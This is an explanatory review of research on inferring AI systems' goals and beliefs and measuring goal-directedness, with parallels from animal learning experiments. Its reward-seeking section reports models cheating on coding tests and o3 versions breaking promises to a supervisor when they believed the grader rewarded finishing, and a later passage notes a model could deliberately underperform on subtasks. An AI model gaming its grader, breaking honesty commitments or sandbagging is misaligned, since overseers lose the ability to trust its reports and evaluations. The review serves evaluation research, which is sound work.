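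The observer also has to assume something about the agent's beliefs. The observer normally uses the true transition function to decide which policy is optimal. If an animal wants food but misremembers which arm holds it, it will turn right, and an algorithm of this kind will infer that it prefers the empty dish.

Allowing for mistakes makes the problem much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's rationality and biases. For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. An animal that always turns left towards food may want food and plan well, may hate food and reliably choose the worst plan for avoiding it, or may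 want nothing and turn left regardless.

Choosing the simplest explanation can't show whether the animal loves food or hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the policy, and an explanation in which the animal wants nothing needs little more than that. The sensible explanation is that the animal loves food and plans well. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that the animal hates food and plans badly, adds only a few instructions to the program.

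The sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the sensible explanation is longer but did not prove it. Their other results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary languages.

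Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows the complete policy. People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For instance, assuming that animals don't systematically seek what they hate rules out the reversed explanation.

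Such assumptions can also be slightly wrong. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour affect the inferred reward. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the kinds of error each standard model can tolerate.

### Predicting a competent agent in a new setting

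An agent can be unpredictable even if it makes no mistakes and we know its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in a new environment. They assumed that the agent chooses the best action according to its own world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment.

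One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, two-fifths of patients have good blood pressure. A makes all of these patients better, and B makes half of them better. The AI then has to treat people who are also taking a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. With the second drug, A could help anywhere from two-fifths of patients to all of them, and B anywhere from one-fifth to four-fifths. A's success rate minus B's could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

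The AI's world model implies one figure in this range, but its past behaviour doesn't show which, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose. If the observer also doesn't know the AI's goal, past behaviour puts no limits on the difference in value the AI assigns to the treatments. Partial knowledge of the goal helps a little. If a patient who gets better by the doctors' measure also gets better by the AI's own measure with a probability of at least 0.9, the difference must lie between −0.64 and 0.82.

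Some beliefs are even harder to infer. By one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if its expected result would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group, such as another race. Bellot and colleagues proved that any behaviour in training is consistent both with an AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense and with it believing they are very unfair.

### More environments and evidence from inside

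Bellot and colleagues proved that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range of world models it might have. If the medical AI's training also included a trial in which everyone took the second drug, the observer would know what it believes about the treatments there. An observer who knows the agent's goal can recover much of its world model if the agent performs well under enough different conditions, as the section on capable agents explains.

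Observing a system in more environments can also reveal its goal. Suppose an animal can run left for a chance of food or right for guaranteed water. If it switches sides when the probability of food passes one half, it values food twice as much as water. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, which shows that observing optimal behaviour under every possible transition function identifies the reward function, except for its zero point and unit.

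But the animal's switch reveals its values only if the animal knows the odds and always picks what it likes best. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) think language model agents are unlikely to meet the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result, which they list in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent must be able to observe everything relevant, maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments.

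They therefore combined behavioural tests with activation probes. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless, yet the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it wrongly expected to need the key or was drawn to keys for some other reason.

In the same study, probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the agent's internal activity, including the agent's approximate position and the goal's location. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A probe for whether the agent represented a locked door could help explain why it took the key. This assumes that the agent uses the information the probe finds, which researchers can check by editing the agent's internal activity, as with the Othello networks. Probing for goals is harder because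 researchers can't look up what an agent wants the way they can look up where a square is.

### Changing beliefs to reveal a goal

Another approach is to change either beliefs or values and hold the other fixed. If Ana and Ben hear the same trusted forecast and it gives them the same beliefs, any remaining difference in their choices must come from their values. With animals, psychologists often change the values instead, by making a food less attractive while leaving the animal's knowledge unchanged.

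*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. One model may do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two models behave identically. To distinguish them, the researchers made models believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers intended.

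The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. The documents described what the grader or the developers wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the models could not copy the behaviour.

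A model could follow a grader's preference because it infers that users share it, so changing only the model's belief about the grader was not enough to isolate reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a similar inference in a model that researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

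The researchers therefore set the two preferences against each other and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred style f and the developers preferred the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developers prefer f)

A model that prefers f for its own sake uses it equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the developers has a gap of −100.

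The method mostly gave the right answer for models with known goals. The researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time, but on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned that way. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

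Researchers tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points |
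| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader gap also grew during training on coding style, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any party's preferences. But all the evidence about growth comes from one training run.

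The method assumes that the documents affect the gap only by changing the intended beliefs. The documents clearly had other effects, since both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often after reading them. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the copies removes any effect that is equal in both. But if the grader's documents were more convincing than the leadership's, the comparison wouldn't remove that effect, because it would favour the grader in each copy. This could distort the size of a gap, though the researchers argue that it can't explain why the gap grew during training, since they used the same documents throughout.

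A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may not be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may never have absorbed the new belief or may have failed to recall it during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that models often answered direct questions about the documents correctly but didn't always use the information when writing code.

Finally, the measure doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval for another reason, such as to avoid being modified by its developers. Both change their behaviour when they come to believe something new about what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change a different belief, for example by convincing the model that the grader's scores no longer affect whether anyone modifies it.

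## How can goal-directedness be measured apart from ability?

The experiments on reward-seeking tested whose approval a model pursues, but not how hard it tries. Effort is difficult to measure because an animal that often fails to find food may be bad at finding it or may not care much about it. The first formal measures of goal-directedness in AI research did not separate ability from effort, because they were based only on how well a goal explains what a system does.

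### Does a goal explain the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we predict some things best from their physical make-up and others best by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. This stance helps a lot with a strong Go program, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of all the weights in its network. It doesn't help much with a falling stone, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is curved. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both kinds of description are about equally simple.

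Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system move and compares two explanations. One is that the system is a "device", which reacts to its immediate surroundings by simple rules, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". The other is that it is an "agent", which has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half, works out how likely the movements are under each, and updates with Bayes' rule.

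They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was by far the more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was over 900 times as likely as the device explanation. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents whose goals can change.

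In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent explanation was nearly 100,000 times as likely as the device explanation, so this wandering route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta balloon. The calculation therefore measures how confident an observer should be that a system has one of the listed goals, but not how fully the system pursues that goal or whether the detour came from confusion or a lack of interest.

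MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that varies by degree. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The observer first states a possible goal as a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer then works out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming that its behaviour is as random as its average success allows. With two directions to choose from, this gives

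probability of going towards the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β is called the rationality parameter. It is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, and it grows without limit as the mouse approaches perfection. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real mouse, which in this case is the natural logarithm of 2 and gives a probability of 0.8. Finally, the observer subtracts the average log score of a coin toss from the average log score of this prediction, using natural logarithms:

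(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged. If the observer doesn't know the goal, a program can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

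The researchers also tested the score in a small simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind. The score fell towards zero as they made an agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

MacDermott and colleagues included every level of competence so that an agent wouldn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed. But β then has to cover both inability and indifference. The three animals described earlier each find the food on only 74% of trials, the first because its memory is faulty, the second because it lacks interest and the third because it stumbles. All three enter the left arm 90% of the time, so they all score 0.37.

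### Comparing what a system does with what it could do

Everitt and colleagues addressed this problem by measuring ability first. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Given how accurately the model can measure blocks, it should manage 18 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is

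(16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5

A second model's towers also average 16.5 cm, but it is so bad at measuring that it could not do any better, so it scores 1. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. A score above 1 means that the examiner has underestimated the system's abilities.

The same formula separates the second animal from the other two. An animal that turns at random finds the food on half the trials, and one that always turns left finds it on 80%.

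| Animal | Food found | Food found with full use of its abilities | MacDermott and colleagues' score | Everitt and colleagues' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sometimes misremembers the good arm | 74% | 74% | 0.37 | 1 |
| Sometimes doesn't care about the food | 74% | 80% | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Sometimes stumbles into the wrong arm | 74% | 74% | 0.37 | 1 |

The second animal's score of 0.8 equals the share of trials on which it cared about the food. But the formula gives the same score to the first animal, whose world model is wrong, and the third, which lacks execution skill. "Ability" includes both knowledge and execution, so the score separates willingness from ability but doesn't separate knowledge from execution.

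### Building towers out of blocks

To use the formula, an examiner has to find out how well a system could do if it used its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues did this by splitting each task into subtasks and testing every model on each subtask separately.

The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and acted by typing commands. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10% of the block's height. They were told in the instructions that repeated measurements would help. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm with one reading and about 0.27 cm with the average of nine.

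The first task is to build the tallest two-block tower, and the relevant subtask is estimating heights. The researchers asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors. The simulation took a set of blocks from the real task, added one of the recorded errors to each height, stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height.

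For example, suppose three blocks are 9.5, 8.9 and 8.6 cm high, and the program draws errors of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.3 cm. The blocks then seem to be 9.3, 8.6 and 8.9 cm high, so the simulated builder stacks the first and third. Its tower is 18.1 cm high, and the best possible tower is 18.4 cm. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the performance to expect from a model that makes full use of its ability to measure.

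The second task gave the models the heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Its subtasks were thinking of possible arrangements, calculating the towers' heights, and choosing the best arrangement. In the third task, the models also had to build the towers. The environment replaced a fifth of their commands with random actions and added a distracting passage from Wikipedia to a fifth of its updates. The fourth task combined the first three, so the models had to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

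The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Gemini, three of GPT and two of Claude. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

Models often fell short because they took too few measurements. All eight took significantly fewer per block when the estimate was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but it went ahead without doing so and built worse towers than it could have.

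Goal-directedness differed from performance in the building task. No model built the towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as they had in the separate test of building. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect in that separate test but did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their scores were lower.

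The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Two simpler measures of persistence gave similar rankings, with some exceptions. One was how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height, where Gemini 1.5 Flash did not fit the pattern. The other was how high a model rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down, where the Gemini models did not fit.

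Encouragement had a limited effect. The researchers prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash with either "really go for it" or "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". It built taller towers with the first prompt and shorter ones with the second, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than the simulations predicted it would if it fully used its abilities.

### Does a low score mean a lack of willingness?

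A model might do worse on a larger task simply because language models often become less accurate as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by guiding the Gemini models through the subtasks in sequence in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. It may partly explain the shortfall for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations on the combined task with four or more blocks.

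A model might also plan poorly, failing to see how the subtasks fit together. The transcripts suggest that this usually wasn't the problem, because the models nearly always understood that they should measure the blocks before choosing among them. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

The assumption that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones is more difficult to check. If a model makes only half an effort on everything, its subtask results will understate its abilities, and it may score 1. The score therefore measures the drop in effort between a small task and a larger one. A model that deliberately did badly on the subtasks would look more goal-directed than it was.

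The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish tasks quickly, and both aims conflict with taking many measurements. A low score could mean that a model is pursuing little of anything, or that it is fully pursuing a mixture of goals the examiner didn't ask about.

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these models kept inventing the environment's replies. All eight models they tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. No one appears to have replicated the study directly, but later experiments are relevant to parts of it.

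Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of prompts much more broadly. They added short messages to a varied set of tasks for five models, none of them reasoning models. One message promised a $1,000 reward, and another warned that the task was probably too hard and that there was no point in trying. The discouraging messages reliably made answers shorter and worse, but the encouraging ones helped only sometimes. Because the model and the task stayed the same, the model's abilities presumably did too. But a model might have taken "no point in trying hard" as an instruction to write a short answer, and followed it.

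Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100. Higher ratings went with better performance (an average correlation of 0.33 for ratings given before the task), but the ratings seem to mix willingness with ability, as β does. When the models rated separate aspects of their motivation, the answers fell into two groups, one about wanting to do the task (interest, value and challenge) and one about being able to do it (mastery and lack of fear). The two groups correlated at 0.66, and both helped predict the overall rating.

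*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were. The models may have lacked the skill to explore well rather than the willingness, and the result can't distinguish between the two without a separate test of that skill.

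Another way to keep ability out of the measurement is to use tasks so easy that any system could do them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used this approach to measure traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. For instance, a model has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money, a comparison so simple that its skill at arithmetic hardly matters. If it picks a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101, but not over a blue pot with $200, it has a mild preference for red.

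Easy tasks work well for measuring preferences but less well for measuring effort, because they give a system little opportunity to hold back. The 28 traits in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* include intrinsic motivation and the need for achievement, which is the tendency to hold one's own work to a standard of excellence. The paper checks its test questions but does not yet measure any model with them. It compares the range of trait levels that should lead to a correct answer, as recorded by each question's generator, with the range that a second language model inferred. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

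### Separating knowledge from execution

Everitt and colleagues' final goal-directedness score combines knowledge and execution, but their subtask results give some information about each. An examiner could use the simulation to find out whether knowledge or execution limits a model more.

Suppose two models could each build towers averaging 16.5 cm with full use of their abilities. The first misjudges the heights of the blocks, and the second judges them perfectly but sometimes stacks the wrong block. The examiner could rerun the simulation with perfect height estimates in place of the recorded errors. The first model's expected tower would rise to 18 cm, and the second's would stay at 16.5 cm. Giving the models perfect execution instead would raise the second model's expected tower and leave the first's unchanged.

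This would still not be a complete test of a world model, because estimating a height also depends on the willingness to take measurements and the skill to average them, and a model may know many things about blocks that the task doesn't require. But an engineer could use it to decide whether to improve the model's estimates or how it builds.

### Judging actions by the agent's own map

A fully goal-directed system can still choose the wrong action if its beliefs are false. Arghal and colleagues therefore judged the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, against both the real grid and the map of it they decoded from the model's internal activity.

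The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Because nothing was hidden, it did not need to explore or remember what it had seen. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open spaces to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves followed a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's mistakes depended on the grid's difficulty rather than its orientation.

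The experiments with keys tested whether anything distracted the model from its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it sometimes picked up the useless key, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of those runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

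A score based on success would barely show this distraction, because the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs with a key and no door. Looking at where the wrong moves went revealed much more than counting them.

The researchers decoded the model's map of the grid by training probes on its activations to identify what was in each square. The probes were right for about 70% of squares, and on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. They recovered the walls less well. The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The model may have made these mistakes because its map was wrong.

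This figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs. On a fairly open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (87%) slightly better than the decoded map (83%). If the decoded map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, the model's moves should fit it at least as well as they fit the real grid.

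The researchers also looked for plans in the model's activity. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from its activity before it began to reason, and 66.5% of the time from its activity afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the earlier activity, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the activity contained some information about a route, though most of it concerned the next step.

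There is much less evidence that the model uses this map than there is for the Othello networks. The researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed its choices only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect.

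Beliefs and goals are easier to read in a system that stores them separately. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe an agent in a T-shaped maze. Its beliefs and preferences are separate parts of its program, so an examiner can inspect or change either one. They measure its agency by empowerment, which is how much its actions can influence what it will observe. But empowerment measures a kind of ability. If food is on the left 80% of the time, an animal in the maze that observes only whether it finds food has an empowerment of about 0.28 bits, whether it is hungry or full.

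### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's formal model fits a system, and other observers could reasonably use other models. Dennett's intentional stance suggests a similar conclusion, because it justifies talk of goals by how useful such talk is for prediction.

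Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that a system cannot affect: the mouse in a grid without cheese, a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so it doesn't show that the goal is absent.

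The capability-based score handles these cases better. Full use of the system's abilities would achieve no more than random behaviour, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score. This is the right result because the test cannot reveal whether the system has the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a measure of this kind could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. The score is still unreliable when full use of a model's abilities would do only slightly better than random behaviour. If it would add only 0.2 cm to the height of a random tower, an error of 0.1 cm in the model's average tower height changes the score by 0.5.

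The score is less useful when several agents interact. In another of their examples, two mice look for the same cheese, and each can see what the other does. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. How well a mouse could do depends on the other mouse's strategy, which in turn depends on what that mouse expects the first to do. An examiner could make one mouse follow a fixed rule, but the other's score would then hold only against that kind of opponent.

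Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They mainly criticise the method in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which trains a classifier on the internals of example systems to recognise goal-directed ones. They object that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system, as when a mouse is looking for cheese but represents it only as something yellow.

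Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the information was missing, because a network's weights determine its behaviour, and someone could presumably identify its task by running it on examples of both. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may just have been unable to extract the answer.

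Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or something to stop its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to a goal always produces a new goal, and the same behaviour may fit both. MacDermott and colleagues admit a related problem with their own score. If the observer counts a system's actions as possible goals, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because it can be described as wanting to do what it does.

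The capability-based score avoids part of this problem because the examiner states the goal in the prompt. But the model may interpret that goal differently. Suppose one strategy takes 20 measurements and builds an 18 cm tower, and another takes four and builds a 16.5 cm tower. If the goal is height alone, the first strategy is better. If the goal also includes finishing quickly, and each measurement subtracts the equivalent of 0.1 cm, the strategies are worth 16.0 and 16.1 cm, so the second is slightly better. A model that chose the second strategy would get a low score for pursuing height alone, even if it was fully pursuing the combination of height and speed.

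A goal-directedness score has to be relative to a stated goal, just as predictive power is relative to a stated set of questions. Examiners who agree on the goal, the environment and the way to test abilities should still get the same result, apart from sampling error, so the score isn't subjective. They can also test whether one description of a goal is better than another by changing the situation. For example, if a mouse ignores cheese that it can eat only tomorrow, it doesn't simply want cheese. If a model takes many more measurements when the prompt says that time doesn't matter, it was probably trying to save time before.

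## Do animals and people know things they do not act on?

Psychologists tried to separate what an animal knows from how hard it tries long before AI researchers wrote formulas for the difference. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, and a second group never did. A third group found no food until the eleventh day.

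The rats that always got food improved steadily, while the rats that never got any improved only a little. The third group ran much like the second until the food appeared. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, reports that by day 12 the third group performed as well as the rats that had eaten in the maze every day. *Tell me why*, a paper on memory, adds that the third group later ran even faster.

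On day 12, the rats in the third group had found food in the maze only once, while the first group had found it eleven times. The third group can't have learned the whole maze from one meal, so they must have learned most of it earlier, when they seemed to be learning very little. Tolman called this latent learning. As Ormrod (2008) explains, Tolman proposed that reward affects whether an animal shows what it has learned, not whether it learns. Tests that let a machine explore before giving it a goal rely on the same idea.

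### What had the rats learned?

Tolman and his opponents agreed that rats get faster and make fewer errors with practice. His opponents explained this with stimulus-response theories, in which training strengthens the link between a situation, such as a particular junction, and a movement, such as a left turn. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they liked to compare this to a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing ones. If only reward can strengthen these links, the rats should have learned nothing from ten days in the maze without a food reward.

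One reply is that the rats did get a reward, because reaching the end got them out of the maze. *Tell me why* gives this as the reason that even the rats that never found food improved slightly. Ten days of small rewards could have trained the rats to make the correct turns, and the food then gave them a reason to hurry.

Even if this reply is right, the rats knew more on day 10 than they showed. It only challenges Tolman's view of what they knew. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes two of the possibilities Tolman considered. A rat may learn to turn right at the junction, like the habitual runner, or it may learn to head for the place where the food is, using something more like a map. Either rat would run faster once food appeared, so faster running doesn't show which of the two it learned.

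Tolman later used the sunburst maze to test whether rats form a mental map. Rats learned a roundabout route to food and then faced a fan of straight paths, one of which led roughly towards it. A rat with a mental map should take that path. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat the experiment, Duvelle and Grieves found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take shortcuts.

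Latent learning itself has held up better. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that it appeared even in mazes with doors that stopped rats from retracing their steps. But the kind of experience the rats had beforehand made a significant difference. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, some rats explored the maze for five days, with each trial ending when they reached the empty spot where food would later be, while others only got used to being confined. What a rat learns without reward therefore depends on where it goes, and may be much less than a complete map.

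Historians also disagree about what Tolman was claiming. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that his 1948 paper on maps continued a debate among behaviourists, and that later psychologists were wrong to think it renounced behaviourism.

### Taking the reward away

*Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge* (Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten et al., 2019) uncovered hidden knowledge in mice by removing a reward, whereas Tolman had added one nearly ninety years earlier. Thirsty mice got water for licking a tube after a target tone and nothing for licking after another tone, the foil. In the middle of each day's training, the researchers removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials and watched whether the mice still licked.

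After about 1,500 trials, the mice seemed to have learned little, because they licked after almost every tone. But without the tube, they licked after the target and mostly ignored the foil. Mice that pressed a lever and rats that went to a food cup showed the same pattern.

| Animals and response | With reward: target | With reward: foil | Without reward: target | Without reward: foil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
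| 14 mice, licking | 96% | 82% | 93% | 19% |
| Mice, pressing a lever | 95% | 80% | 87% | 38% |
| 6 rats, share of time spent at a food cup | 61% | 50% | 70% | 31% |

The mice can't have learned the difference during the unrewarded trials, because as soon as the tube returned, they went back to licking after the foil 78% of the time. Removing the tube also doesn't make mice appear to know a difference they haven't learned. In the first 500 trials of training, mice did not reliably tell the tones apart with or without it.

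Seven mice reached expert performance on unrewarded trials after an average of 1,765 trials of training, but took 4,728 to reach it on ordinary trials. A scientist who relied on ordinary trials could therefore look for the brain changes that accompany learning thousands of trials too late.

A mouse that knows the foil is worthless may lick anyway because licking after every tone is a sensible policy. Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that this policy earned the most water early in training. OneNeuro (2025), a Johns Hopkins University site, describes some of these apparent mistakes as animals testing the limits of their knowledge. The mice may also have been too excited by the water to hold back, since they responded faster when it was available. The licks look the same whether the mouse is pursuing its goal well or lacks self-control.

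### Hidden knowledge or more caution?

Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, repeated the experiment with 60 people and explained the result differently. The participants saw twelve unfamiliar figures, one at a time. Pressing a button won money for half the figures and lost money for the other half. The researchers gave no feedback in five blocks of 36 trials.

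The participants distinguished the figures better without feedback, according to a standard measure of sensitivity. They pressed for the winning figures 8 percentage points less often and for the losing ones 15 points less often. In the model that best fit the individual choices, only a general readiness to press differed between the two conditions. The participants were more cautious without feedback, but their choices did not depend more strongly on what they had learned.

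A general change can have such uneven effects because people already press for winning figures nearly every time. Suppose the log-odds of pressing are 4 for a winning figure and 1 for a losing one, or probabilities of 98% and 73%. If caution subtracts 1.5 from both log-odds, the probabilities become 92% and 38%. Correct presses fall by 6 percentage points and mistaken ones by 35, even though the log-odds still differ by 3.

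The same arithmetic suggests that caution can't fully explain the mice's behaviour. A general reluctance strong enough to reduce licking after the foil from 82% to 19% would also have reduced licking after the target from 96% to about 54%, but it fell only to 93%. This check is rough because it uses averages over 14 animals, but it agrees with Kuchibhotla and colleagues' models, in which a simple shift in the threshold for licking fitted the data worse than a change in how strongly the mice held back. So the human result may come from caution alone, while the mice probably had some knowledge that they didn't show in their ordinary behaviour.

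Kuchibhotla and colleagues also reanalysed a 1984 experiment in which eight rats pressed a lever for sugar while one signal warned of a shock and another was safe. When the experimenters left out the shocks, the rats still slowed down during the warning but pressed more during the safe signal, so their behaviour distinguished the two signals better. A general reluctance to act can't explain this, but a general reduction in fear might.

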